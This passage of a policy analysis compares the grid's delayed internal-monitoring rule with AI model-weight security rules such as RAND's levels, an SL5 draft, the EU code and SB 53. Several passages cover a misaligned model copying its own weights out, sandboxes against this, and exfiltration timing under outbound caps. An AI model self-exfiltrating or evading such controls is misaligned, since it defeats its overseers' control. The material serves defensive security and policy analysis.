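FERC left the schedule to NERC. The drafting team chose three years for control centers and five for other sites, the range that BPA and the MRO forum had called a minimum. The team had proposed those periods in its first draft, so the failed ballot did not lengthen them. NERC explained that utilities might have to take equipment out of service to install sensors, and that some power plants would need to wait for a scheduled outage.

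Cost explains the scope of the rule fairly well. The objections grew with the number of sites, and the trade associations pointed to companies with several hundred locations. NERC warned that the supporting equipment for low impact sites would be prohibitively expensive, partly because many are remote and have little bandwidth. FERC accepted much of this argument when it narrowed the rule. Even Consumers, which had already paid for monitoring elsewhere, warned that extending it to low impact systems could take effort away from more important systems.

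Cost also helps explain who adopted monitoring voluntarily. Consumers is a large company that could pay for its own monitoring. The rural cooperatives got federal money to develop their tool, and Littleton's utility later used federal funding to install its sensors.

Cost is a less convincing reason for having no rule at all. Control centers are relatively few, and ITC, the transmission company that objected most strongly to the proposal, told FERC that the inspection already required there would make internal monitoring easier and cheaper. Soon after 2016, FERC or NERC could have written a rule limited to control centers, which would have avoided most of the expense.

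### Auditing a judgment about anomalies

In its 2022 proposal, FERC asked whether utilities would have trouble documenting compliance. The trade associations answered that a baseline of legitimate traffic requires "significant judgments" unique to internal monitoring. An auditor would have to assess those judgments, and a utility could not be sure in advance that the auditor would agree.

This concern was one reason the drafting team moved the baseline into the examples of evidence and FERC left low impact systems out of the standard.

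The difficulty of auditing is a weaker explanation for the long wait. Requirement R1.5 in version 5 already let utilities choose how to detect malicious communications at an access point, and auditors have to decide whether the chosen method counts, as they do under CIP-015-1. NERC could have applied similar wording to traffic inside the perimeter a decade earlier, and that rule would have been no harder to audit than today's standard.

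Officials may still have avoided proposing a rule because they expected it to be hard to audit. They did not have to record their reasons, so this is difficult to confirm or dismiss.

### Sensors that bring their own compliance duties

Before any rule required sensors, a utility that installed one on a regulated network could make the sensor itself subject to the CIP standards. A cautious compliance manager might have concluded that installing one could only increase the utility's risk of being fined.

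NERC tried to remove this worry with its 2021 practice guide, which covered monitoring sensors, central collectors and information sharing. (FERC's proposal dates the guide to January 4 in the text and June 4 in a footnote.) NERC wrote the guide in response to the Department of Energy's initiative, which suggests the uncertainty was serious enough to hinder a program the federal government wanted utilities to join.

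Questions remained after the guide was published. NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2023), published with the first draft of the monitoring requirement, explained that a monitoring system might count as an EACMS or as a store of protected information about the grid's computers. Utilities commonly chose the second, which NERC considered acceptable.

Two months later, NERC told commenters that a monitoring system is not automatically an EACMS. It said such systems monitor logins poorly because they cannot accurately detect whether an encrypted login succeeded. But if a utility had no other way to monitor electronic access to a machine, its monitoring system would probably be an EACMS.

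If the data server in the example network keeps its own record of logins, the utility can treat the sensor on the control center's switch as a source of sensitive information and protect what it collects. If the server cannot record logins and the utility relies on the sensor instead, the sensor probably becomes an EACMS. It must then meet CIP-007's logging requirements, among others, and from October 2029 the utility must also monitor network segments connected to it.

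This risk may have slowed voluntary adoption before 2021, but it did not stop Consumers. It also does little to explain why there was no mandate, because NERC could clarify its position in a guide without waiting for a ballot. Its main effect on the rule may have been to leave FERC and NERC with fewer early adopters to learn from.

### Few publicly known incidents

If regulators were waiting for a serious attack at home, a proposal should have followed soon after one. The sequence of events fits this better than it fits any of the other explanations:

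- **December 13, 2020:** FireEye discovers the SolarWinds campaign.
- **May 7, 2021:** Colonial Pipeline learns of the ransomware attack on its office systems.
- **May 12, 2021:** The president orders federal agencies to improve how they detect intrusions and encourages companies to do the same.
- **July 28, 2021:** The president signs the memorandum on control systems.
- **September 30, 2021:** Speakers at FERC's reliability conference call for more monitoring inside utilities' networks.
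- **January 20, 2022:** FERC proposes the rule.

After a decade without a proposal, the first and last events came only 13 months apart. At the conference, the head of NERC's information-sharing center said SolarWinds and Colonial showed a need for "heightened visibility". FERC also quoted a White House adviser's remark, "If you can't see a network, you can't defend a network," made to reporters two months after the discovery of SolarWinds.

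The outages in Ukraine complicate this explanation. They were public by 2016 and more relevant to the grid than either American case, since the attackers opened breakers. Yet FERC did not propose internal monitoring for another five years. An attack abroad was apparently not enough, perhaps because American utilities could believe their perimeters were stronger. SolarWinds made that harder to believe, because many utilities had installed the malicious update.

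The US utility incidents that best support the rule became public too late to have caused it. Littleton learned of its intruders in November 2023, ten months after FERC's order, and federal agencies first disclosed in 2024 how long Volt Typhoon had been in some victims' networks.

The lack of monitoring may also have delayed the requirement. A utility that does not monitor its internal traffic is less likely to find an intruder, so fewer intrusions become public and regulators see less reason to require monitoring. Littleton might have taken much longer to discover its intruders if the FBI had not called. The lack of known incidents before 2020 was therefore poor evidence that utilities were safe, though it helps explain why nobody proposed a rule.

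### Germany, pipelines and nuclear plants

Germany moved faster. Its IT Security Act 2.0, which took effect in May 2021, required operators of critical infrastructure, including energy networks, to have attack-detection systems by May 1, 2023. That gave them just under two years, compared with the five years and eight months American utilities will have had between FERC's order and the first compliance date.

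The German parliament itself wrote the duty into law, so it did not need an industry ballot. German operators also had to find equipment and specialists, which suggests that NERC's three years were not a technical minimum. But a short deadline may have led some operators to install weaker systems, and the German duty does not specifically require a sensor inside every important network.

Germany's audit also grades how fully an operator has set up logging, detection and response. The Federal Office for Information Security uses a scale from 0 to 5, where level 3 means that the operator meets all the mandatory requirements. An auditor can therefore record that a system exists but is incomplete, which the severity levels in CIP-015-1 do not allow. A high grade does not show what share of intruders the system would catch.

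US pipelines are the clearest case of an incident leading to a rule. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, relied on voluntary guidelines until the Colonial Pipeline attack in May 2021. It issued its first mandatory directive that month and a second in July, and it had the power to issue both without first asking for public comment. A revised directive in July 2022, 14 months after the attack, required continuous monitoring and detection at the most critical pipelines.

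The speed had drawbacks. Pipeline companies complained that the July 2021 directive was too prescriptive, and TSA rewrote it a year later to focus on results. Many of the monitoring measures in the new version also concern communication with outside systems, so the directive is only partly comparable with CIP-015-1. TSA goes further than NERC on effectiveness by requiring operators to test regularly whether their security measures work. These tests should produce better evidence than documents alone, but the public cannot see the results.

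Nuclear plants got a rule much earlier, in 2009, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required them to be able to detect, respond to and recover from cyberattacks as well as prevent them. The rule grew out of security orders that the NRC had issued after September 11, 2001, and it came before the "assume breach" approach was mainstream. It did not specifically require plants to monitor traffic between internal machines.

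The NRC writes its own rules, licenses every plant and approves each plant's cybersecurity plan. This direct authority let it start early. It had only about a hundred reactors to oversee, and a serious accident at any of them could be catastrophic. Even so, the plants took until about 2017 to put their full programs in place. That is longer than the grid will have taken between FERC's order and the first compliance date.

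All three cases suggest that a regulator can act sooner when its rules do not need an industry vote. The pipeline case is also evidence that incidents matter, but the other two show that a government can act without a major attack on its own infrastructure. Germany's parliament passed its law in April 2021, before the Colonial attack, though SolarWinds was already known worldwide.

### How the explanations rank

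The 11-year wait before the proposal had different causes from the delay after it. The table lists the explanations in order of importance over the whole period.

| Explanation | Before January 2022 | After January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Few known incidents in the US | Strongest, because the proposal came 13 months after SolarWinds | Little effect |
| Cost and staffing | Moderate, but weak for control centers | Strongest, since it accounts for much of the three- and five-year compliance periods |
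| Immature tools | Plausible in the early 2010s, weaker by 2020 | Moderate, mainly through limited supply |
| Industry ballot | May have discouraged NERC, but not FERC | Moderate, mainly through the narrower scope |
| Difficulty of auditing | Possible, but without direct evidence | Changed the text more than the dates |
| Compliance risk from sensors | Slowed volunteers more than regulators | Little effect |

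The case for ranking incidents as the main explanation is weaker than it looks. In 2021, the shock of two attacks coincided with a new White House policy and a federal program to spread monitoring tools, so a regulator responding to any one of them would have acted at about the same time. The Ukraine case does not help separate these causes, because in 2016 American regulators had neither a domestic attack nor a White House campaign for monitoring to respond to, and the tools may still have been immature.

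Cost, staffing and tools are also hard to tell apart. A product that a specialist must adjust every week could be called either immature or expensive. The obstacle ratings from NERC's 2023 survey might have helped, but they are not public and cover only the systems that the rule leaves out.

The dates when early adopters installed monitoring would be more useful. If Consumers and similar utilities had it running on their control networks by 2015, immature tools would explain little of the delay. If they installed it only in 2020 or 2021, immature tools should rank higher among the causes, perhaps above cost.

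## What AI weight-protection rules require against an intruder already inside

AI companies may also have intruders already inside their networks. They most need to protect their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Several laws, codes and frameworks written since 2024 address weight theft. They differ in whether a developer must detect or contain someone who already has access, and in who checks compliance.

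### Why weights are a target

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organization RAND, explains that weights are the end product of everything expensive in AI development. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, but not the training data or the computers that processed it. RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

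A developer can cut off a customer who asks its model for help with hacking, but it has no control over a stolen copy. A stolen copy could do more harm as models improve. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of whether AI can find and exploit software flaws on its own.

RAND cited past leaks of model weights from Meta and Mistral, and considered at least one of the two models among the best of its day.

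Size helps the defenders. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so copying them takes time and produces a lot of traffic.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report introduced five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which much of the later work on weight security uses. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of measures against someone inside |
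|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs |
| SL2 | Most professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Logs of all sensitive interactions, monitoring of weight copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Automated anomaly detection, decoys, software that makes weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, logs protected by hardware |
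| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for an intruder already inside. RAND left insiders out of the SL2 threat model, although it called them "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level". At SL3, it wrote, "one must assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities", which is close to the principle of "assume breach".

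Suppose an intruder takes over a researcher's account and wants to copy a one-terabyte weight file. At SL2, the company would log the access and might notice a new copy on its network. At SL3, the account could reach the weights only through software designed to prevent copying, a second person would have to approve sensitive actions, and a detection system would look for unusual behavior. At SL4, hardware would also limit how quickly the file could leave.

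RAND's higher security levels include tests of these measures. SL3 includes an elite outside red team that also tests insider threats, and SL4 includes repeated attempts to steal the company's weights.

The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about two of the main measures against insiders. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Some called output limits extremely useful, while others said they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use. The experts agreed far more about security levels SL1 and SL2.

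RAND described its levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company can claim a level without anyone outside checking.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to research know-how. It describes five similar levels and lists 44 possible methods of attack. Know-how is harder to contain than weights because an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation.

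### A cap on outbound data

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

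The draft puts the most sensitive weights in "Weight Enclaves". Each enclave is in a single facility, on a larger network with no outside connections, and runs only tested and signed code. Hardware at the enclave's edge limits how much data can leave per second, which should prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected".

The time a theft would take is the size of the file divided by the cap. For the one-terabyte file, if the intruder could use the whole allowance:

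- at 1 megabyte per second, copying would take about 12 days
- at 100 kilobytes per second, about 116 days
- at 10 kilobytes per second, about three years

An intruder could shorten these times by storing each weight less precisely, which makes the file smaller and the stolen model somewhat worse.

The strictest of these caps would let out roughly 1,700 words of plain text per second, which might be enough for a research team but not for a chatbot with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues designed their network for training and internal use, and they concede that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. To save capacity, they suggest removing the model's written reasoning before its answers cross the boundary.

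The cap is meant as a fallback. The draft also calls for monitoring, including checks for unusual traffic and for data hidden inside ordinary messages. Critical operations on the protected models would need authorization from two people. Transfers too large for the cap have to travel on encrypted drives, so the protection also depends on the people who handle the drives.

Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat. They expect many of the same defenses to help, but their draft has no measures specifically for it.

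Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though the task force notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. Nobody has to follow the draft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practices at frontier AI companies do not reach SL5. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, the task force's leader said that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops.

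### The EU's duty and its code of practice

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most advanced models, to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty is binding and covers weights, but the article does not mention weights, insiders or monitoring. *Recital 115*, which helps interpret the duty but creates none itself, refers to model theft and accidental leaks and suggests securing the weights.

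A voluntary code of practice sets out the details, and a company can rely on it to show that it complies with Article 55. A company that does not follow the code must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The initial signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI, according to MLex (2025).

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must include insider threats, which the code defines to cover "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. A signatory therefore cannot exclude its own staff, or a model that tries to copy itself, from the goal.

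The goal must also cover outside groups that do not work for a state, which the code describes as about ten professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. A signatory must add any "other expected threat actors", which could include foreign governments, though the code does not name them. The minimum attacker a signatory must plan for is therefore far weaker than the one in the SL5 draft.

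Several of the code's measures apply to someone who is already inside:

- a register of every device and location that stores weights, with alerts if anyone copies them to an unmanaged device
- interfaces that make weights hard to extract, for example by limiting the rate of output
- a limit on how many people can reach the weights without going through such an interface
- sandboxes, or isolated environments, that keep a model from copying itself out
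- tools to detect malicious activity "on all networks and devices", and a security team that responds

For the last measure, a signatory can install endpoint detection and response (EDR) "and/or" an intrusion detection system. EDR looks for suspicious behavior on individual computers, while an intrusion detection system can inspect the traffic between them. A signatory could arguably choose only EDR, which would leave a version of the gap that the CIP standards had before CIP-015-1, although EDR usually records much more than the device logs that CIP-007 requires. The code's reference to "all networks" supports a stricter reading, but EDR alerts are the only ones it requires a team to monitor.

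Signatories may replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective, if they justify the change to the Commission's AI Office. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download.

### Who checks in the EU

A signatory must give the AI Office a report by the time it puts a model on the market. It describes the Security Goal, the security measures and how they meet the goal, and includes any available outside security reviews. Weights are worth stealing as soon as training ends, so the most sensitive period may be over before the AI Office receives the report.

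The code calls for outside reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and leaves the company to judge its own expertise. It does call for frequent red-teaming and periodic tests of employees' integrity.

If someone steals the weights, the company must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. The code counts the theft itself as a serious breach, so the company must report it even if nobody has been hurt.

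The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

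*The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with companies the European Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. For companies that signed the code, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow it. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory that ignored the detection measures would have to explain itself to a regulator that can fine it.

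The Commission's list of powers does not include inspecting a company's network. Access to a model can show what it can do, but not whether someone has copied it. Officials would have to rely largely on the company's documents, or on an employee who used the whistleblower tool described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The experts who led drafting of the security chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

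### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects, including protecting unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

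The words "internal or external" in SB 53 mean that a developer must address insiders, but the law sets no minimum for what the developer does about them. Suppose one company's framework says that staff review every access to the weights within a day, but they take a week. That company has violated the law. A second company, whose framework says that staff review access only when they suspect a problem, complies if they do so, even though its protection is weaker.

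The public may not be able to compare the two. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. A developer has good reason to keep the location of its sensors secret, but the same redactions could hide that it has very few.

The Attorney General can seek civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The law requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, but it does not provide for regular outside audits. An earlier version would have required such audits every year from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly.

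SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The usual deadline is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that stolen weights count if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied the weights and used them quietly, the theft would not meet that test, so the state might never hear of it.

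### New York's RAISE Act

New York first enacted a stronger duty and then weakened it. The version the governor signed in December 2025 required developers to maintain a safety protocol with "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Developers had to have protections as well as publish them. "Reasonable" is vague, but the state could have argued that a developer with no way to detect an insider had not met the standard.

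A month earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had praised the bill for this reason. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that a duty to have reasonable protections would give the public recourse against companies that failed to protect it.

New York's governor had already agreed with lawmakers to bring the RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53. The amendment became law on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the requirement that a developer's framework cover the security of unreleased weights now matches California's wording. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its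 oversight.

The final act does not require third-party audits but keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Attorney General can enforce some of the act's duties, and a new state office can write rules under it, which might eventually define adequate security in more detail.

### Federal testing of models

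The main federal arrangements made public in 2026 are voluntary and deal with what models can do. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

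The White House has also talked with OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. The framework calls for companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, but the White House does not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor. Outsiders cannot tell whether it includes questions about how a company protects its weights.

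A test before release might show that a model is dangerous enough to need strong protection, but by then an intruder could already have the weights.

### Developers' own commitments

Before these laws, a developer's security commitments were mostly promises in its own safety policy. Companies used such policies to link stronger security to more capable models, often by naming the attackers they intended to stop. In 2024, RAND found that two early examples, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, had "not yet defined concrete plans for security measures".

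SB 53 lets the Attorney General penalize a developer that promises a limit on outbound data in its published framework but doesn't have one. This makes specific promises more valuable to the public, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid them, because a promise to "monitor access to weights" is much harder to violate than a promise to investigate every alert within a day.

A developer can also narrow its commitment by excluding certain attackers. For example, it could write that its defenses are not designed to stop an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service. SB 53 would not clearly forbid this, because the developer would still have described its approach to internal parties. The EU code would make this exclusion harder, because it defines insiders to include people who infiltrate a company for industrial espionage.

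Publishing a framework lets outsiders notice when a company changes its promises. For example, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to such documents, recorded a formatting-only edit to OpenAI's public Frontier Governance Framework on July 6, 2026.

### Classifying the provisions

The table sorts the main provisions by what they do. Boundary controls keep intruders out, internal detection finds those who got in, containment limits what they can take, and disclosure informs the public or a regulator.

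| Provision | Type | Binding? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND SL3: anomaly detection and decoys | Internal detection | No | Nobody outside the company |
| RAND SL4: hardware limits on output | Containment | No | Nobody outside the company |
| Thiergart and colleagues: no outside connections | Boundary control | No | Nobody outside the company |
| Thiergart and colleagues: cap on outbound data | Containment | No | Nobody outside the company |
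| AI Act: "adequate" cybersecurity | Not specified | Yes | European Commission |
| EU code: multifactor authentication and other limits on network access | Boundary control | Voluntary to sign | European Commission, for signatories |
| EU code: detection tools on networks and devices | Internal detection | Voluntary to sign | European Commission, for signatories |
| EU code: output limits and sandboxes | Containment | Voluntary to sign | European Commission, for signatories |
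| EU code: report of stolen weights within five days | Disclosure | Voluntary to sign | European Commission, for signatories |
| SB 53: publish a framework and follow it | Disclosure, plus whatever the company promises | Yes | California Attorney General |
| SB 53: report a theft that causes death or injury | Disclosure | Yes | California Attorney General |
| RAISE Act: publish a framework and report incidents | Disclosure | From January 1, 2027 | New York Attorney General and a new state office |
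| CAISI testing before release | None, since it tests the model | No | CAISI |

No binding provision names a specific measure for detecting or containing an intruder. Article 55 comes closest to requiring one, because the Commission could decide that protection without internal detection is not "adequate". The code would support that decision, since it lists detection tools among the measures its signatories should have.

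## Whether the grid's experience carries over to model weights

The rules for protecting model weights resemble the CIP standards before CIP-015-1 in one respect: no binding provision names a specific measure against an intruder who is already inside. The grid's history suggests an argument for expecting this to last:

1. Mandatory standards tend to preserve the threats that their drafters had in mind.
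2. Audits favor protections that a company can document.
3. Weight-protection rules face both pressures.
4. Such rules will therefore tend to under-specify defenses against insiders and established intruders.

The argument is an inference from the grid's record. Existing comparisons of AI regulation with NERC's system are mostly about who should make the rules and how to enforce them.

### Old threats in current standards

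NERC's first perimeter rule came in 2003, after the discovery that outsiders could dial into grid controls. Ten years later, version 5 of the rules required utilities to check network traffic for attacks at the perimeter, but not yet inside it.

Other industries have had similar problems. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven US security regimes, including the CIP standards, for lessons about AI. It cites a 2020 review of the rules for high-risk chemical sites, which found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. Some companies no longer found the guidance relevant.

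Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests that unless a supervisor applies pressure, an industry body's best strategy is to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop.

But NERC did revise the CIP standards repeatedly, and it is now exploring a parallel "100-series" that would suit cloud services better, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026). Nuclear plants had to be able to detect cyberattacks as early as 2009. Few known incidents and high costs also explain much of the grid's delay, so the first premise holds only in a weak form. Standards can keep up with threats, but somebody has to start each revision, and nobody proposed the one on internal network monitoring for 11 years.

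AI rules start from a more recent picture of the threat than the original grid rules did. The EU code and SB 53 both mention insiders, which the original grid rules omitted. Their estimates of an attacker's strength could still go out of date. The EU code assumes, at a minimum, an outside team of about ten professionals with up to €1 million, and AI is changing what such a team can do.

*Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026), from the US think tank IFP, describes a seven-step test in which an AI model has to disrupt a simulated power plant's cooling tower. In March 2026, the best model completed an average of 1.4 steps. In May, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all seven in three of ten attempts. IFP does not apply this result to the EU code, but the result suggests that a company could meet a requirement based on a fixed attacker budget while real attackers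 became much more capable.

### What audits reward

CIP-015-1 supports the second premise, because two utilities with the same paperwork can have very different monitoring. Mitch and colleagues found related problems elsewhere, including at the Defense Department, which let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until a 2019 audit of a sample of them found weaknesses such as missing multifactor authentication.

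Mitch and colleagues associate box-checking mainly with prescriptive rules. They think flexible rules encourage companies to take security more seriously but may let them underinvest unless a regulator reviews their plans. CIP-015-1 complicates this view because it is flexible but lacks a test of whether the monitoring works, so a utility could still comply largely on paper.

Nobody can say how much this reduces security. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which regimes protect companies best, because there is little public data on results.

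The same pressure exists in AI. California compares a developer's conduct with the framework the developer published, and European officials have to rely largely on documents. Under both arrangements, a developer benefits from a well-written promise of detection whether or not the detection works.

However, a hardware limit on outbound data is one of the best defenses against an established intruder, and it is easy to audit. An auditor could send a test file and time it. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a paper from the research nonprofit MIRI, explains that such limits use only the amount and rate of communication, whereas network taps usually collect its content. An auditor could therefore check the limit without reading a company's secrets. The paper does not make this point about audits, but the point weakens the argument from the grid, because audits may push companies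 away from good internal detection and toward good containment.

The argument's conclusion is therefore too broad. Current AI rules mention insiders but mostly leave open how strong the defenses must be, so a developer's own policy can exclude the hardest cases. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as placing "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope for the safeguards it calls ASL-3, though the same passage promises controls against "basic insider risk".

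### Theft and sabotage

Grid rules mainly guard against sabotage, which requires an intruder to keep control until the moment of attack. The Ukrainian companies could still have prevented the 2015 outage if they had found the attackers on the last day.

The theft of model weights is complete once a working copy leaves the developer's network. RAND says that whoever obtains the weights has a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". A developer that finds the intruder a day later can prevent another theft but cannot undo the first. A perimeter that controls outbound traffic well therefore matters more to a developer than to a utility.

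Grid intruders can also steal data, as Littleton's did when they took maps and passwords, and an intruder at an AI company might want to sabotage a training run. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that an attacker who cannot copy a model might run it unsupervised on the developer's own computers. Redwood considers this probably much less harmful than theft, but a limit on outbound data would do little to prevent it. AI agents that work inside a developer's network are also possible insiders, and many of the same controls would apply to them.

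### How long a copy takes

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The table shows how long they would take to copy under three limits on outbound traffic. It also shows the time for an intruder who uses only a tenth of the developer's outbound allowance, since using all of it would block the developer's normal traffic and attract attention.

| Limit on outbound data | Intruder uses all of it | Intruder uses a tenth of it |
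|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 18.5 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 185 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | About 5 years |

If staff find the intruder after a week, a theft at the full 100 megabits per second will have finished about five days earlier. At 1 megabit per second, the intruder will have about 76 gigabytes, or 4 percent of the file, which would not normally work as a model. Staff can then cut the connection before the intruder copies the rest.

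If detection takes longer than the copying, the limit only delays the theft. Littleton's intruders went unnoticed for about ten months. An intruder copying at a full 1 megabit per second would have finished nearly four months before being noticed. For the copying to take longer than a ten-month intrusion, the limit would have to be about 0.6 megabits per second. For it to take longer than the five years that Volt Typhoon spent in some networks, the limit would have to be about 0.1.

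Storing each weight with a quarter of the precision would cut the 185 days at 1 megabit per second to 46.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes "preliminary" limits on outbound data, introduced in May 2025, and systems that can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. The company hopes eventually to set the limits low enough that an intruder would struggle to finish copying the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of its network. An intruder can avoid attention by copying slowly, but this gives the developer more time to find other signs of the intrusion.

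The main drawback is the effect on legitimate users, whose answers have to cross the same boundary. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they use, but it warns that strict limits can harm users. It proposes that the most capable model send very short answers to a weaker model outside the protected area, which would write the full text. This relies on text being easier to compress than weights.

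Redwood's similar scheme would put a weaker model on each side of the boundary, so that the stronger model sends only what the weaker one could not predict. Redwood thought this could plausibly shrink the output a hundredfold. But it gave only about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force a thief to break into the building. It gave about a 60 percent chance that a serious effort to compress and limit outputs would be a useful defense without guaranteeing that a thief would have to break in.

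### Monitoring an AI developer's network

AI developers' modern systems can record logins, file access and running programs in detail, whereas some grid controllers don't use logins at all. A developer investigating a suspicious copy of its weights may therefore have much better evidence than a utility investigating a breaker command.

But detection also depends on knowing what activity is normal, and at an AI company that changes every day as researchers start new experiments, move large files and write new programs. A rule that flags any new connection might work well in a substation but produce mostly false alarms in a research cluster.

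The volume of traffic is another problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that monitoring methods from ordinary office networks may be infeasible for the extremely heavy internal traffic in training clusters. The specialized networks between AI chips also lack points where a defender could inspect or block traffic. A requirement modeled directly on CIP-015-1 could therefore be hardest to meet on the machines that hold the weights.

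Thiergart and colleagues would make the most sensitive part of the network more like a control network. Their draft would ban interactive programming inside the enclaves that hold model weights and move most AI-generated experiments outside them. This should make activity in the enclaves more predictable, but it could slow research that needs direct access to the weights.

A developer can also respond more freely than a utility, which may need a suspicious server to operate the grid. A developer that stops a training run mainly loses time and money, though the Foundation for American Innovation warns that the cost of idle computers can still complicate the decision.

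There are few frontier AI developers, whereas about 1,636 organizations fall under the CIP standards. Mitch and colleagues think this could allow regulators to work with each company directly and tailor their oversight. The small number also makes expensive tests more practical. Keeping pace is harder, because AI systems can change within months, while utilities will have had more than five years between FERC's order and the first monitoring deadline. Official guidance is also still developing. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) was an initial public draft in July.

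### Proposals to copy the NERC model

Some writers think AI should have a regulator like NERC. In CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, Christopher Covino calls the division of labor between NERC and FERC "a good model for AI". Industry experts would write standards, and a technically competent government agency would oversee them. He expects this to be more politically acceptable than direct regulation, but acknowledges concerns about lax standards and industry capture of the regulator.

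The monitoring standards partly support those concerns, since NERC's drafting team narrowed its text after utilities rejected the first version. But FERC later restored much of what the team had removed, which is the kind of oversight Covino wants.

Thomas wants the AI industry's supervisor to have more power than FERC. He argues that FERC can order NERC to address a subject but cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response. This somewhat understates FERC's powers, because section 215 lets it act against NERC for violating an order, but FERC cannot write the replacement standard itself. Thomas would let an AI supervisor set a deadline and impose its own rule if the industry's response fell short. He would also create a standing committee of companies' safety officers, modeled on a NERC technical committee, to warn the board about new risks.

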